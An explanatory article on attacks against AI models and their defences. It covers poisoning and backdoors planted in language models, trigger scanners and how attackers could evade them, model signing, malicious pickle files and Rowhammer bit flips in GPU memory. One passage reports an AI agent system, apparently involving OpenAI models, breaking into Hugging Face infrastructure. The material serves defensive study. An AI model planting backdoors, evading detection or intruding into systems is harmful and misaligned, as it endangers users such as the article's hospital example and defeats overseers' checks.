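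The experiment also assumed that the documents get into the dataset. Anthropic thinks this is the attacker's main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. It is unclear how hard this is in practice. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for pre-training. The Dolma share is about 1,700 times the 0.00016% that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model, so the amount of text required probably doesn't protect models from this attack.

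The fine-tuning result looks more pressing for the pharmacy company because outside contractors write some of its example answers, and a few hundred bad entries among 100,000 would be easy to overlook.

### Altered copies of open-weight models

An attacker can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on his own examples and publish the result as an improved version, without having to get anything past the developer's filters. Several researchers showed in 2026 that this takes little effort.

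The security company ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the model, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, disclosed a project's credentials when its trigger appeared. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) cites the company's figures, which show that the trigger worked every time, clean prompts never activated the behaviour, and the training cost less than $50.

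Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that attackers could take over. Digital Trends reports that this cost under $100 and took about an hour, and that larger models were easier to compromise. Most of the researchers who report these results work for companies that sell security products, so their findings should be treated with some caution. But the low numbers of poisoned examples are consistent with what Souly and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

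*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer kind of model that keeps part of its knowledge in a large lookup table. The last few tokens of the text determine which entries the model fetches, and a set of weights controls how, and how strongly, those entries feed into the activations. The researchers altered only these weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changing 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion weights, or 0.019%.

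They then trained a separate copy of the model for each of two standard collections of harmful requests and tested each copy on its collection. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the 115 requests from HarmBench and 64.0% of the 50 from AdvBench. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%, no higher than the original model's. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered model got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference that could be due to chance.

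A different trigger raised the success rate to 67.0% on HarmBench. When the group added a similar memory to an older DeepSeek model, the trigger worked 79.5% of the time, but the model also complied 23.9% of the time without the trigger, which an ordinary safety test would detect.

BadEngram leaves the lookup table and the main body of the network unchanged, so a user who hashes only those parts will find nothing wrong. When Fogel and colleagues checked the complete set of files against a list signed by the publisher, the altered model failed. However, a signature cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed.

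### Controlling and filtering the data

The developer can start by limiting whose text it trains on. For post-training data, that means knowing which contractor wrote each example, so that the developer can pull and inspect one person's work. Pre-training data comes from millions of websites, too many for anyone to vet.

Some web datasets are only lists of addresses, and whoever trains on them downloads the pages later. In between, a domain can expire, and an attacker can buy it and change its pages. If the people who compile the list also publish a hash of each page, the trainer can discard any page that has changed, but this loses some good text because many harmless pages will have changed too. It is simpler to store one frozen copy of the pages and train only from that, though this solves only part of the problem of planted data.

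Freezing the data doesn't protect against text that was already malicious when the copy was made. An attacker who knew when a site like Wikipedia makes its periodic copies could edit an article just beforehand, and the edit would stay in the copy even if volunteers reversed it ten minutes later. A trainer can reduce this risk by using only versions of an article that have survived for several days. If somebody later discovers a trigger, the trainer can also search the frozen copy for it and count the documents that contain it.

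Because the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, the value of a filter is easy to work out. If a filter catches a share *r* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must plant

*250 / (1 − r)*

of them. A filter that catches 90% pushes the requirement up to 2,500 documents, and one that catches 99% pushes it up to 25,000. Even a mediocre filter can defeat a small attempt, since catching 60% of 250 documents leaves 100, which was too few at every size Souly and colleagues tried.

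This calculation assumes that the filter's chance of catching each document stays the same whatever the attacker does. The documents in the experiment would probably be easy to catch, because hundreds of random tokens in a row look unlike other web text. But examples of insecure code look like ordinary code, and an adaptive attacker would write them to pass the filter. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and others, who taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for the trigger would not find the poisoned documents.

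### Training the behaviour away

Further training on clean text may weaken a backdoor planted by poisoned text. Souly and colleagues tested this on the models that switched to German, training them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended in a complex way on how the poison had been spread through the earlier data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The team drew no general rule from these three cases.

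Clean training removes a backdoor slowly because each step corrects the model's response to text that doesn't contain the trigger. The response to the trigger changes only as a side effect. Safety training has the same weakness. Anthropic showed in earlier work that several standard methods failed to remove backdoors, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably remove them.

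Targeted latent adversarial training looks more promising in that analysis. During training, the defender alters the model's activations to push it towards bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. The defender needs some idea of the bad behaviour but not of the trigger, and the method improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes another method, which relies on internal mechanisms that an unknown backdoor shares with the defender's own harmless backdoor.

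After using any of these methods, the pharmacy company would struggle to tell whether the backdoor was gone. A researcher who planted the trigger can easily measure the attack success rate, but the company doesn't know the trigger, so it would see normal answers both before and after the treatment.

### Scanning finished models for triggers

A scanner tries to find the trigger from the finished model. The best-known recent one comes from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner proceeds roughly as follows:

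1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which often makes the model repeat fragments of its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It cuts this output into short strings.
3. It puts each string into prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scoring checks for several reactions to a trigger. One is a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger tokens attend mainly to each other and little to the rest of the prompt. Another is a drop in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Entropy is 10 bits if 1,024 tokens are equally likely and zero if only one is possible. A poem can open in many ways, so entropy is normally high after a request for one, but it falls close to zero if a trigger makes the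 model always produce the same sentence.

The scanner also uses the fact that triggers are often "fuzzy", so it needn't recover the exact phrase. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger could set off the behaviour, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted one caused harmful answers. Souly and colleagues, however, found that their models mostly ignored similar but not identical triggers. Fuzziness therefore seems to depend on how the attacker trained the model, and an attacker who knew about the scanner would have a reason to train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

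Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors it had planted. AI News reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It needs access to the weights, so customers who can only reach a model through an online service can't use it. It requires no training or knowledge of the backdoor, so it is practical to run on many models.

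The sample of 13 clean models is very small. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would have an 88% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.99¹³), and one that wrongly flags 20% would still flag none about one time in 18. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Microsoft says the method works less well when a trigger leads to varied output, such as many kinds of insecure code, because the entropy does not collapse in the same way. The method may also miss triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify its own model. ProjectDiscovery's model and BadEngram's both did something more complicated than print a fixed sentence, and BadEngram's has 176 billion weights, which is far outside the tested range.

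A trigger can also be a subject or an idea, with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The paper's own scoring method ranked this text second, but meaningless strings of numbers ranked first and third. The test covered only the scanner's premise, on a single model, but it suggests that a topic leaves much weaker traces than a phrase.

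Attackers can already build such triggers. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes planting the same concept-triggered backdoor in five open models. It found that concepts were harder to train as triggers than phrases, but once the training works, there is no string to search for. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover triggers of this kind from a model's internals, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

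Other researchers monitor the activations while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers, called linear probes, that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without knowledge of the trigger. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 99%. The paper warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew the trigger separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They also found that an internal feature that detects the trigger need not control the behaviour, so switching it off may change nothing.

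### How far to trust an alarm

Backdoored models are presumably rare, so a scanner has the same trouble with false alarms as a filter looking for a few poisoned documents. If a hub has 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag 90 backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
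|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8%. The scan is still informative, because a flagged model is about 80 times as likely to have a backdoor as a model picked at random, while an unflagged model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having one. But a hub that deleted every flagged model would delete about eleven clean models for each one with a backdoor.

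The result depends heavily on how common backdoors are among the models scanned. If 1 in 10 has one, which might be true of copies uploaded by new and anonymous accounts, 91% of the same scanner's alarms are correct. It therefore makes sense to check where a model came from first. Microsoft and NVIDIA give the same advice in guidance quoted by Help Net Security, "establish provenance before behavior", and tell companies to record a model without a signature as an open risk.

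According to AI News, the main option after an alarm is to discard the model, since Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair anything. That is easy if the model was a free download and a clean substitute exists. A company that has spent months fine-tuning the model will want to check the alarm first, and it can start with the scanner's ranked list of candidate triggers. In an isolated test system, an engineer can add the top candidates to a few hundred ordinary prompts and compare the answers with those to the same prompts without them. If one candidate reliably causes harmful answers, such as a pharmacy model recommending an overdose, the alarm was correct. If none does, the alarm was probably false, although the real trigger may be missing from the list.

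## Signing model files so that changes show

A hospital that downloads a model can rarely tell whether it contains a backdoor, but it can check whether the files are the ones the publisher released. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which the chip company NVIDIA helped define, sets out a common way to do this. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in NGC, its online model catalogue, since March 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked within OpenSSF to produce a free library for signing and checking models.

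### Signing and checking, step by step

The publisher carries out the first five steps, and the customer the last.

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same list always produces the same bytes.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files as they were.
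4. A certificate ties the key to a named identity, such as a company or an employee's account.
5. A public log records the signing.
6. Before loading the model, the customer's software checks the identity and the signature, hashes the files again and compares each result with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to reject the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest that lists a hash for every file in the collection, rather than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's settings file, and both signatures would still be valid. Listing a hash for each file also lets a computer hash several files at once. If a hub offers the same model in several formats, a customer can check the one it uses without checking the others.

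The certificate is necessary because a key alone doesn't show who owns it. A company can get a certificate from a certificate authority, but it must then guard the matching secret key for years. Google instead recommends Sigstore, a set of free signing services. An engineer or an automated publishing job logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for a temporary key. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal, but could still take over the account.

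The log hashes its entries in pairs, as the one in Atlas does, so about 30 hashes are enough to prove that a signing is among a billion entries. The pharmacy company can search the log for signatures in its name and find any it didn't make. The log also makes it harder to give one hospital a different signed model from everyone else's, because the second signature would be public too. Google says this rules out such an attack, but someone still has to check the log and notice the second signature. Publishers who use ordinary certificates may not have a log, and NVIDIA's instructions for checking its models rely on a certificate and don't include a log search.

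### One changed weight, tokenizer or setting

Suppose the pharmacy model consists of three files. The table gives the start of each file's hash (invented for this example) before and after an attacker changes that file.

| File | Hash in the manifest | The attacker's change | Hash on loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f1a… | One weight goes from 0.125 to 0.126 | c82e… |
| Tokenizer | 90bd… | The entries for "mg" and "mcg" swap places | 17f3… |
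| Configuration | e26c… | A number that scales the activations doubles | 5da8… |

The check fails after any one of these changes and shows which file is wrong. The change to the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model uses and back, may be the most dangerous of the three. When the model's answer is 50 micrograms, the altered tokenizer prints "50 mg", a thousandfold overdose, even though every weight is correct. The configuration file sets how the software uses the weights, so editing it can also alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

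The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the manifest's signature would fail verification. He could also sign the new manifest with his own key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whose signatures it accepts. CoSAI puts the check of the signer first, before the comparison of hashes.

An attacker could also add a fourth file. The three original hashes would still match, and the software might load the extra file along with the original three. The check therefore has to reject files that the manifest doesn't list, and CoSAI suggests that model hubs do the same when a publisher uploads a model.

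### Files that run code when they load

PyTorch's traditional pickle files can run code when they are loaded. Each file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and one kind of instruction calls a named function with given inputs. PyTorch needs these calls to turn stored bytes back into tables of weights, but an unrestricted loader will call almost any function named in the file, including one that starts another program.

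Safetensors files contain no such instructions, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. But some models also require the user to run separate Python files, so a repository can contain both a safe weight file and a malicious script.

Attackers have already hidden programs in model files, according to F5 Labs research reported by Help Net Security. F5 Labs, a security company, also warns that a hub's own scans do not guarantee safety. A signed pickle file can still be malicious, and CoSAI gives the example of a customer who bans the format even for signed models.

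The hospital has to check a pickle file before loading it, because any code inside runs during loading. CoSAI recommends checking the file straight after the download and ideally again just before loading the model from disk into memory, since someone could change the file in between.

### If the model hub itself is compromised

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a widely used model hub. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed its own models' involvement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The Stack reports that the company also described its published software packages as "verified clean".

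Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports the company's later findings that no unauthorised package had gone out and that the machines it examined had not written to its database. He points out that the intruder may still have had the access needed to change something. The host's customers mostly have to trust its investigation.

After a break-in at a model host, a customer with a signed model can hash their copy again and check the result against the publisher's signature, whatever happened on the host's machines. A customer with an unsigned model can compare it with a copy from before the break-in, if they kept one.

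How well a signature protects a model depends on how the customer uses it. Suppose a pharmacy company signs its model with a key kept outside the hub that hosts it, and an intruder can rewrite any file on the hub. If the intruder changed the weights, the signature check would fail. But they could also delete the signature, and a hospital that accepts unsigned models would load the altered copy without a warning. The intruder could also offer an older version that has a known flaw but a valid signature. To prevent that, the hospital needs to know which version it should be getting.

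Signing eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model only if every customer checks the signature, refuses unsigned models and knows whose signature to expect. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates this risk is too strong without those conditions. Hubs could help by checking signatures between upload and download, but a hub that an intruder controls can't be relied on to do so.

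NVIDIA both signs and hosts the models in its catalogue, which raises a related problem. It instructs customers to fetch its certificate from the catalogue's web service, so an intruder who controlled that service might replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful customer would get the certificate once by another route and keep it. Similarly, a thief with only the pharmacy company's upload password could replace its model but couldn't sign the replacement, whereas a publisher that stores its signing key with the hub could lose the password and the key at once.

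### How long a check takes

Checking a model means reading every byte. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that this takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, checking the 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would take six to seven minutes. Downloading it at one gigabit per second takes about 17 minutes, so one check after each download is probably acceptable.

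Frequent checks are harder to justify. A company that starts new servers all day doesn't want each one to wait several minutes for a check. An organisation may also have many variants of a model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing 10,000 variants of 50 gigabytes each, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours.

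Ordinary hashing is slow partly because it works in sequence. SHA-256 combines each block of data with the result from the previous block, so each block must wait for the one before it. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, runs on the GPU and removes most of this waiting. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, then hashes the results in pairs until one remains. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so this takes about twenty rounds.

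In most settings, the fastest version hashed the weights in place in GPU memory. It was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain on GPT2-XL using the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, the gain was at most 30 times on the main test GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times on GPT2-XL. Signing took another 9 milliseconds. A simpler version first copied all the weights into one continuous block of memory, which needed an extra 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL, compared with 54 megabytes for the fastest version.

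These tests don't show how Sentry would perform on a model spread over dozens of GPUs, because the largest model tested, GPT2-XL, fits easily on one. Sentry's final hash also differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same data, so a customer can use Sentry only if the publisher computed and signed the hash in the same way.

Spoczynski and Melara, two of the designers of Atlas, have built a similar system at Intel Labs. They say it cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model "from minutes to seconds", with a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure can apply only to weights already on the GPU. They give the speed of the connection from the main processor as about 32 gigabytes per second, so moving 100 gigabytes takes at least three seconds. Gan and Ghodsi's timings are better evidence because they are for named models on named GPUs, while these are general claims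 about the design.

Hashing the weights on the GPU can also detect tampering that a check on the main processor would miss. An attacker with access to the memory or the connection could change the weights after that check, on their way to the GPU. Hashing them on arrival would detect this, but not a change made later, while the model is running. Intel's system would eventually have the hardware attest that the check ran correctly, but this depends on a future link between Intel's shielded virtual machines and GPUs. Sentry has no such proof, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's own system is secure. Sentry also hashes the weights only after loading them, so it can't stop a pickle file from running code while it loads.

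Sentry can also check training datasets. Training shuffles the examples, and ordinary hashes depend on order, so Gan and Ghodsi hash each example separately and add the hashes, keeping only the last digits of the sum. For example, if three examples have the hashes 5, 9 and 4 and the system adds modulo 16, the total is 2 in any order (18 − 16). If someone replaces the second example with one whose hash is 8, the total becomes 1. Real hashes are far longer, which makes it hard to construct a different set of examples with the same total.

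On a dataset of 50,000 small images, hashing and checking signatures took 13% of data preparation time, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor. But the total is complete only after a full pass through the data. By then the model has trained on any altered examples, so the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A check that covers only a model's weights may miss tampering elsewhere. A network also has a computation graph, which lists the operations that the software performs with the weights, such as multiplying, adding and comparing. Some formats, including ONNX, store this graph with the model. In 2024, HiddenLayer described ShadowLogic, a method that hides a backdoor in the graph without changing the weights.

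Suppose a model computes the answer *f(x)* from an input *x*. An attacker adds a few operations that set *t* to 1 if the input contains a trigger and to 0 otherwise, and changes the output to

*y = (1 − t) f(x) + t c*

where *c* is an answer the attacker has chosen. Without the trigger, the model works exactly as before. With it, the output is always *c*. A hash of the weights alone still matches, and a malware scanner may find nothing because the extra operations are ordinary arithmetic. HiddenLayer also reported that such backdoors survive fine-tuning, which makes sense because fine-tuning normally changes the weights and not the list of operations.

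An OMS manifest that covers every file would reveal a graph altered after signing. Sentry's check would miss the change, because Sentry hashes only the tables of weights. Safetensors files contain no graph, so the user has to get the graph from other software and check that software too.

A signature reveals only changes made after signing, so the time of signing matters. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, and CoSAI warns that an insider could change a model between the end of training and that signing. CoSAI recommends signing at both points, and the earlier signature can be linked to a record of the training run. NVIDIA's catalogue also includes other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on its copy of Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but a customer needs a signature from Meta or a hash of the original to check whether the copy matches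 it.

CoSAI accepts that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness, so it proposes letting people sign statements about these properties too. An independent laboratory could test the pharmacy model for dangerous doses and sign the score together with the model's hash. If the score proved false, the hospital would know who had signed it and could stop trusting that laboratory.

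### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Many people use altered copies of a model, which the original signature can't verify. Compression, for instance, often means storing each weight with fewer digits. Rounding 0.1234 to 0.12 may hardly affect the model's answers, but it changes the hash, just as sabotage would. The hospital can't tell from the failed check whether the model was compressed or sabotaged.

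Whoever makes the copy therefore has to sign it again. CoSAI's guidance describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature covers one finished model. At the second, each new signature refers to the model it came from, so a hospital can follow a compressed copy back to the pharmacy company's original. The third adds signed details of how the model was made, which software can check against the customer's rules. Such a chain shows who takes responsibility for each change, but not that the change was harmless. But if the compression method always gives the same result, someone with the original can repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

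Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter. The signature on the original remains valid, but the adapter needs its own. Spoczynski and Melara add that something must bind the two together, since a genuine adapter attached to the wrong model could behave unpredictably. When a large model changes slightly, their system rehashes only the changed parts and the branches of the hash tree above them.

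Signing a changed model doesn't make its old safety tests valid again. Microsoft and NVIDIA discuss this problem in a joint paper, which Scovetta (2026) introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the companies warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections even if it performs its tasks as well as before. A hospital that compresses the pharmacy model to run it on cheaper computers should repeat the tests for dangerous doses, even if it made the copy itself.

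The joint paper also explains why testing can't replace signatures: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." It recommends watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model, and keeping other controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has since released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing behaviour. The tools use the two companies' shared list of risks.

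### How many models carry a signature

NVIDIA calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures, and says it has signed all the models it has published there since March 2025. It doesn't say how many there are, and neither NVIDIA nor CoSAI estimates what share of models on other hubs is signed. The known coverage is therefore limited to NVIDIA's own models on NGC. That coverage doesn't show how many customers check the signatures, which they must do themselves with separate software.

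Google planned to build its library into the upload process of model hubs and into training software, so that developers could sign models without changing their own code. This would probably increase adoption more than further guidance would, since many people who upload fine-tuned copies are volunteers with little reason to learn about certificates. NVIDIA may soon be able to try this on a much larger scale, as Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

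Until signatures are common, a hospital that rejects every unsigned model will have few to choose from. It can instead download an unsigned model once, record the hashes of its files and test that copy. If it then runs only files that match those hashes, it will notice any later change, although it can't know whether someone altered the model before the download.

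## Changing weights in GPU memory with Rowhammer

A signature check protects a model only until it is loaded, because the running model uses a copy of the weights in GPU memory. Other programs on the same GPU normally can't write to that copy, because the system gives each program its own area of memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program gets around this separation by reading its own memory so frequently that bits change in neighbouring memory it has no permission to write to.

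Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card and used it to change the weights of neural networks.

### How reading one row changes another

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip regularly refreshes every row. The RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds. To read from a row, the chip must first activate it, and each activation makes cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. After enough activations between two refreshes, a weak cell loses so much charge that its bit reads as the opposite value.

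On the A6000, the weakest cell that Lin and colleagues found took about 12,300 activations of a nearby row to flip. The memory also has a defence, called target row refresh, which tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The team got flips only when it hammered 17 or more rows at once, and concluded that the defence can track at most 16 rows in each of the 384 blocks, called banks, that make up the A6000's memory. An attacker therefore also reads many decoy rows, so that the defence stops tracking the row whose activations flip the target bit.

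The decoys use up most of the attacker's time. The team's method allowed about 393,000 activations in one refresh period, or about 16,400 per row when spread evenly over 24 rows. That was only a third more than the weakest cell needed to flip, so most cells never did.

### Eight flips and five image models

The team tested four banks on each of three GPUs, for 30 hours per bank, with error-correcting memory turned off. It found eight flips on the A6000, with at least one in each of the four banks, and none on a laptop RTX 3080 or a data-centre A100.

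In the attack on a model, the attacker and the victim take turns using one GPU, as some cloud services allow. The attacker finds a weak cell in its own memory and releases the memory containing it. A memory manager common in machine-learning software immediately reassigns released memory to the next program that requests it, so the victim's weights can be stored in the memory that contains the weak cell. The attacker then hammers the neighbouring rows, which it still holds.

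The attack targeted five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. One of them, ResNet50, labelled 80.26% of the test images correctly before the attack and 0.08% after a single bit flip. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. The other four models' accuracy also fell, from between 57% and 77% to about 0.1%.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, with the flip hitting a different weight each time. All 50 took only about half an hour, but an attacker doesn't need that many. On average, the worst result after eight attempts was already a loss of more than 99% of the original accuracy.

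The team tested four of its eight bit flips on the models. Two caused this collapse, and the other two had little effect, leaving ResNet50 at 80.24% accuracy. The effect depended on which bit of the weight was flipped.

### Why the position of the bit matters

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a number *e*, and ten fraction bits that form a number *m*. For ordinary values, they represent

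*(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)*

The closest match to 0.01 has *e* = 8 and *m* = 287, which gives 2⁻⁷ × 1.28. In binary, *e* is 01000. If its top bit flips from 0 to 1, *e* becomes 11000, or 24, and the weight becomes 2⁹ × 1.28, about 655. The flip adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01000 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.00999 |
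| Seventh fraction bit from the bottom | 0.01049 |
| Top exponent bit | 655 |

The two harmless flips in the experiment hit the two fraction bits in this table, and the two ruinous ones hit the top exponent bit.

Each layer multiplies its weights by the incoming activations and adds up the products. If one product is 65,536 times too large, it dominates the sum that is passed to the next layer. Almost all the weights of a trained network are between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a 0 in its top exponent bit. An attacker who can turn that bit from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't need to choose the weight carefully, which explains why so few attempts were enough.

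None of the eight flips landed on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little damage to models in that format. Lin and colleagues expect a longer search to find a flip that does.

### Memory that corrects its own errors

The Hacker News (2025) reports that NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by urging customers to switch on error-correcting memory. This memory stores extra check bits with the data, so it can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two.

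A small grid of bits illustrates how this can work and how it can fail. For each row and column, we record whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

- If one bit flips, one row and one column no longer match the record. The wrong bit is where they cross, so the memory can flip it back.
- If two bits in the same row flip, two columns no longer match but every row does. Something is clearly wrong, but the memory can't tell which row to repair.
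- If three bits at the corners of a rectangle flip, only one row and one column fail to match. They cross at the fourth corner, so the memory "repairs" a bit that was correct. There are now four wrong bits, and the memory reports a successful correction.

NVIDIA hasn't published its own scheme, which presumably uses different arithmetic. The Toronto researchers later inferred from its behaviour that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one check byte. They also saw it turn three wrong bits into four in the same way.

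The check bytes take up about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues also found that data moved to and from memory up to 12% more slowly, and machine-learning programs ran 3% to 10% slower. All eight of their bit flips were single-bit errors, so error correction would have repaired them. The protection is worth these losses for anyone who shares a GPU with strangers, but error correction is normally off on cards like the A6000, and some cloud companies give customers no way to turn it on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with correction built into the memory chips turn it on automatically.

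### From a damaged model to control of the machine

Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, appeared in April 2026. They mainly targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory. If a bit flip changes an entry, the attacker's program may gain access to someone else's memory. If that memory holds another page table, the program can rewrite it to give itself access to everything. It can then change any weight to any value, without needing a weak memory cell where that weight is stored.

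GDDRHammer and GeForge could take over the host computer only if its IOMMU, which limits the memory that a GPU or other device can reach, was off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* notes that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) reports that demonstrations of GPUBreach silently cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% and extracted the weights of large language models.

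Accounts differ on whether error correction stopped these attacks. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, writes that it could only slow them. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, say it stopped all the earlier GPU attacks. Their account is more convincing because they list at most 95 flips per bank for any of those attacks, and two of 95 flips would rarely fall in the same 16 bytes of a 128-megabyte A6000 bank.

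### GPUThor

The GPUThor team, again from Toronto, made flips so common that two or three of them did fall together. Earlier attacks read the decoy rows about as often as the row meant to cause the flips. Reading that row more often hadn't helped, partly because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one. Lin and colleagues found a way to prevent the merging. They also found that target row refresh acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not in every interval as earlier work had assumed. They could therefore read mostly that row for several intervals, and read the decoys just often enough. This raised the number of activations of that row to 6.6 times that of GPUHammer.

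The tests covered four banks on each of four GPUs, for a day per bank. The table gives the results with error correction off. A double or triple flip means two or three wrong bits within 16 bytes. The last column gives the time an ordinary program needed to take over the host computer.

| GPU | Flips found | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
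| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 1.1 minutes |

With the GPUHammer method, the same takeover took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

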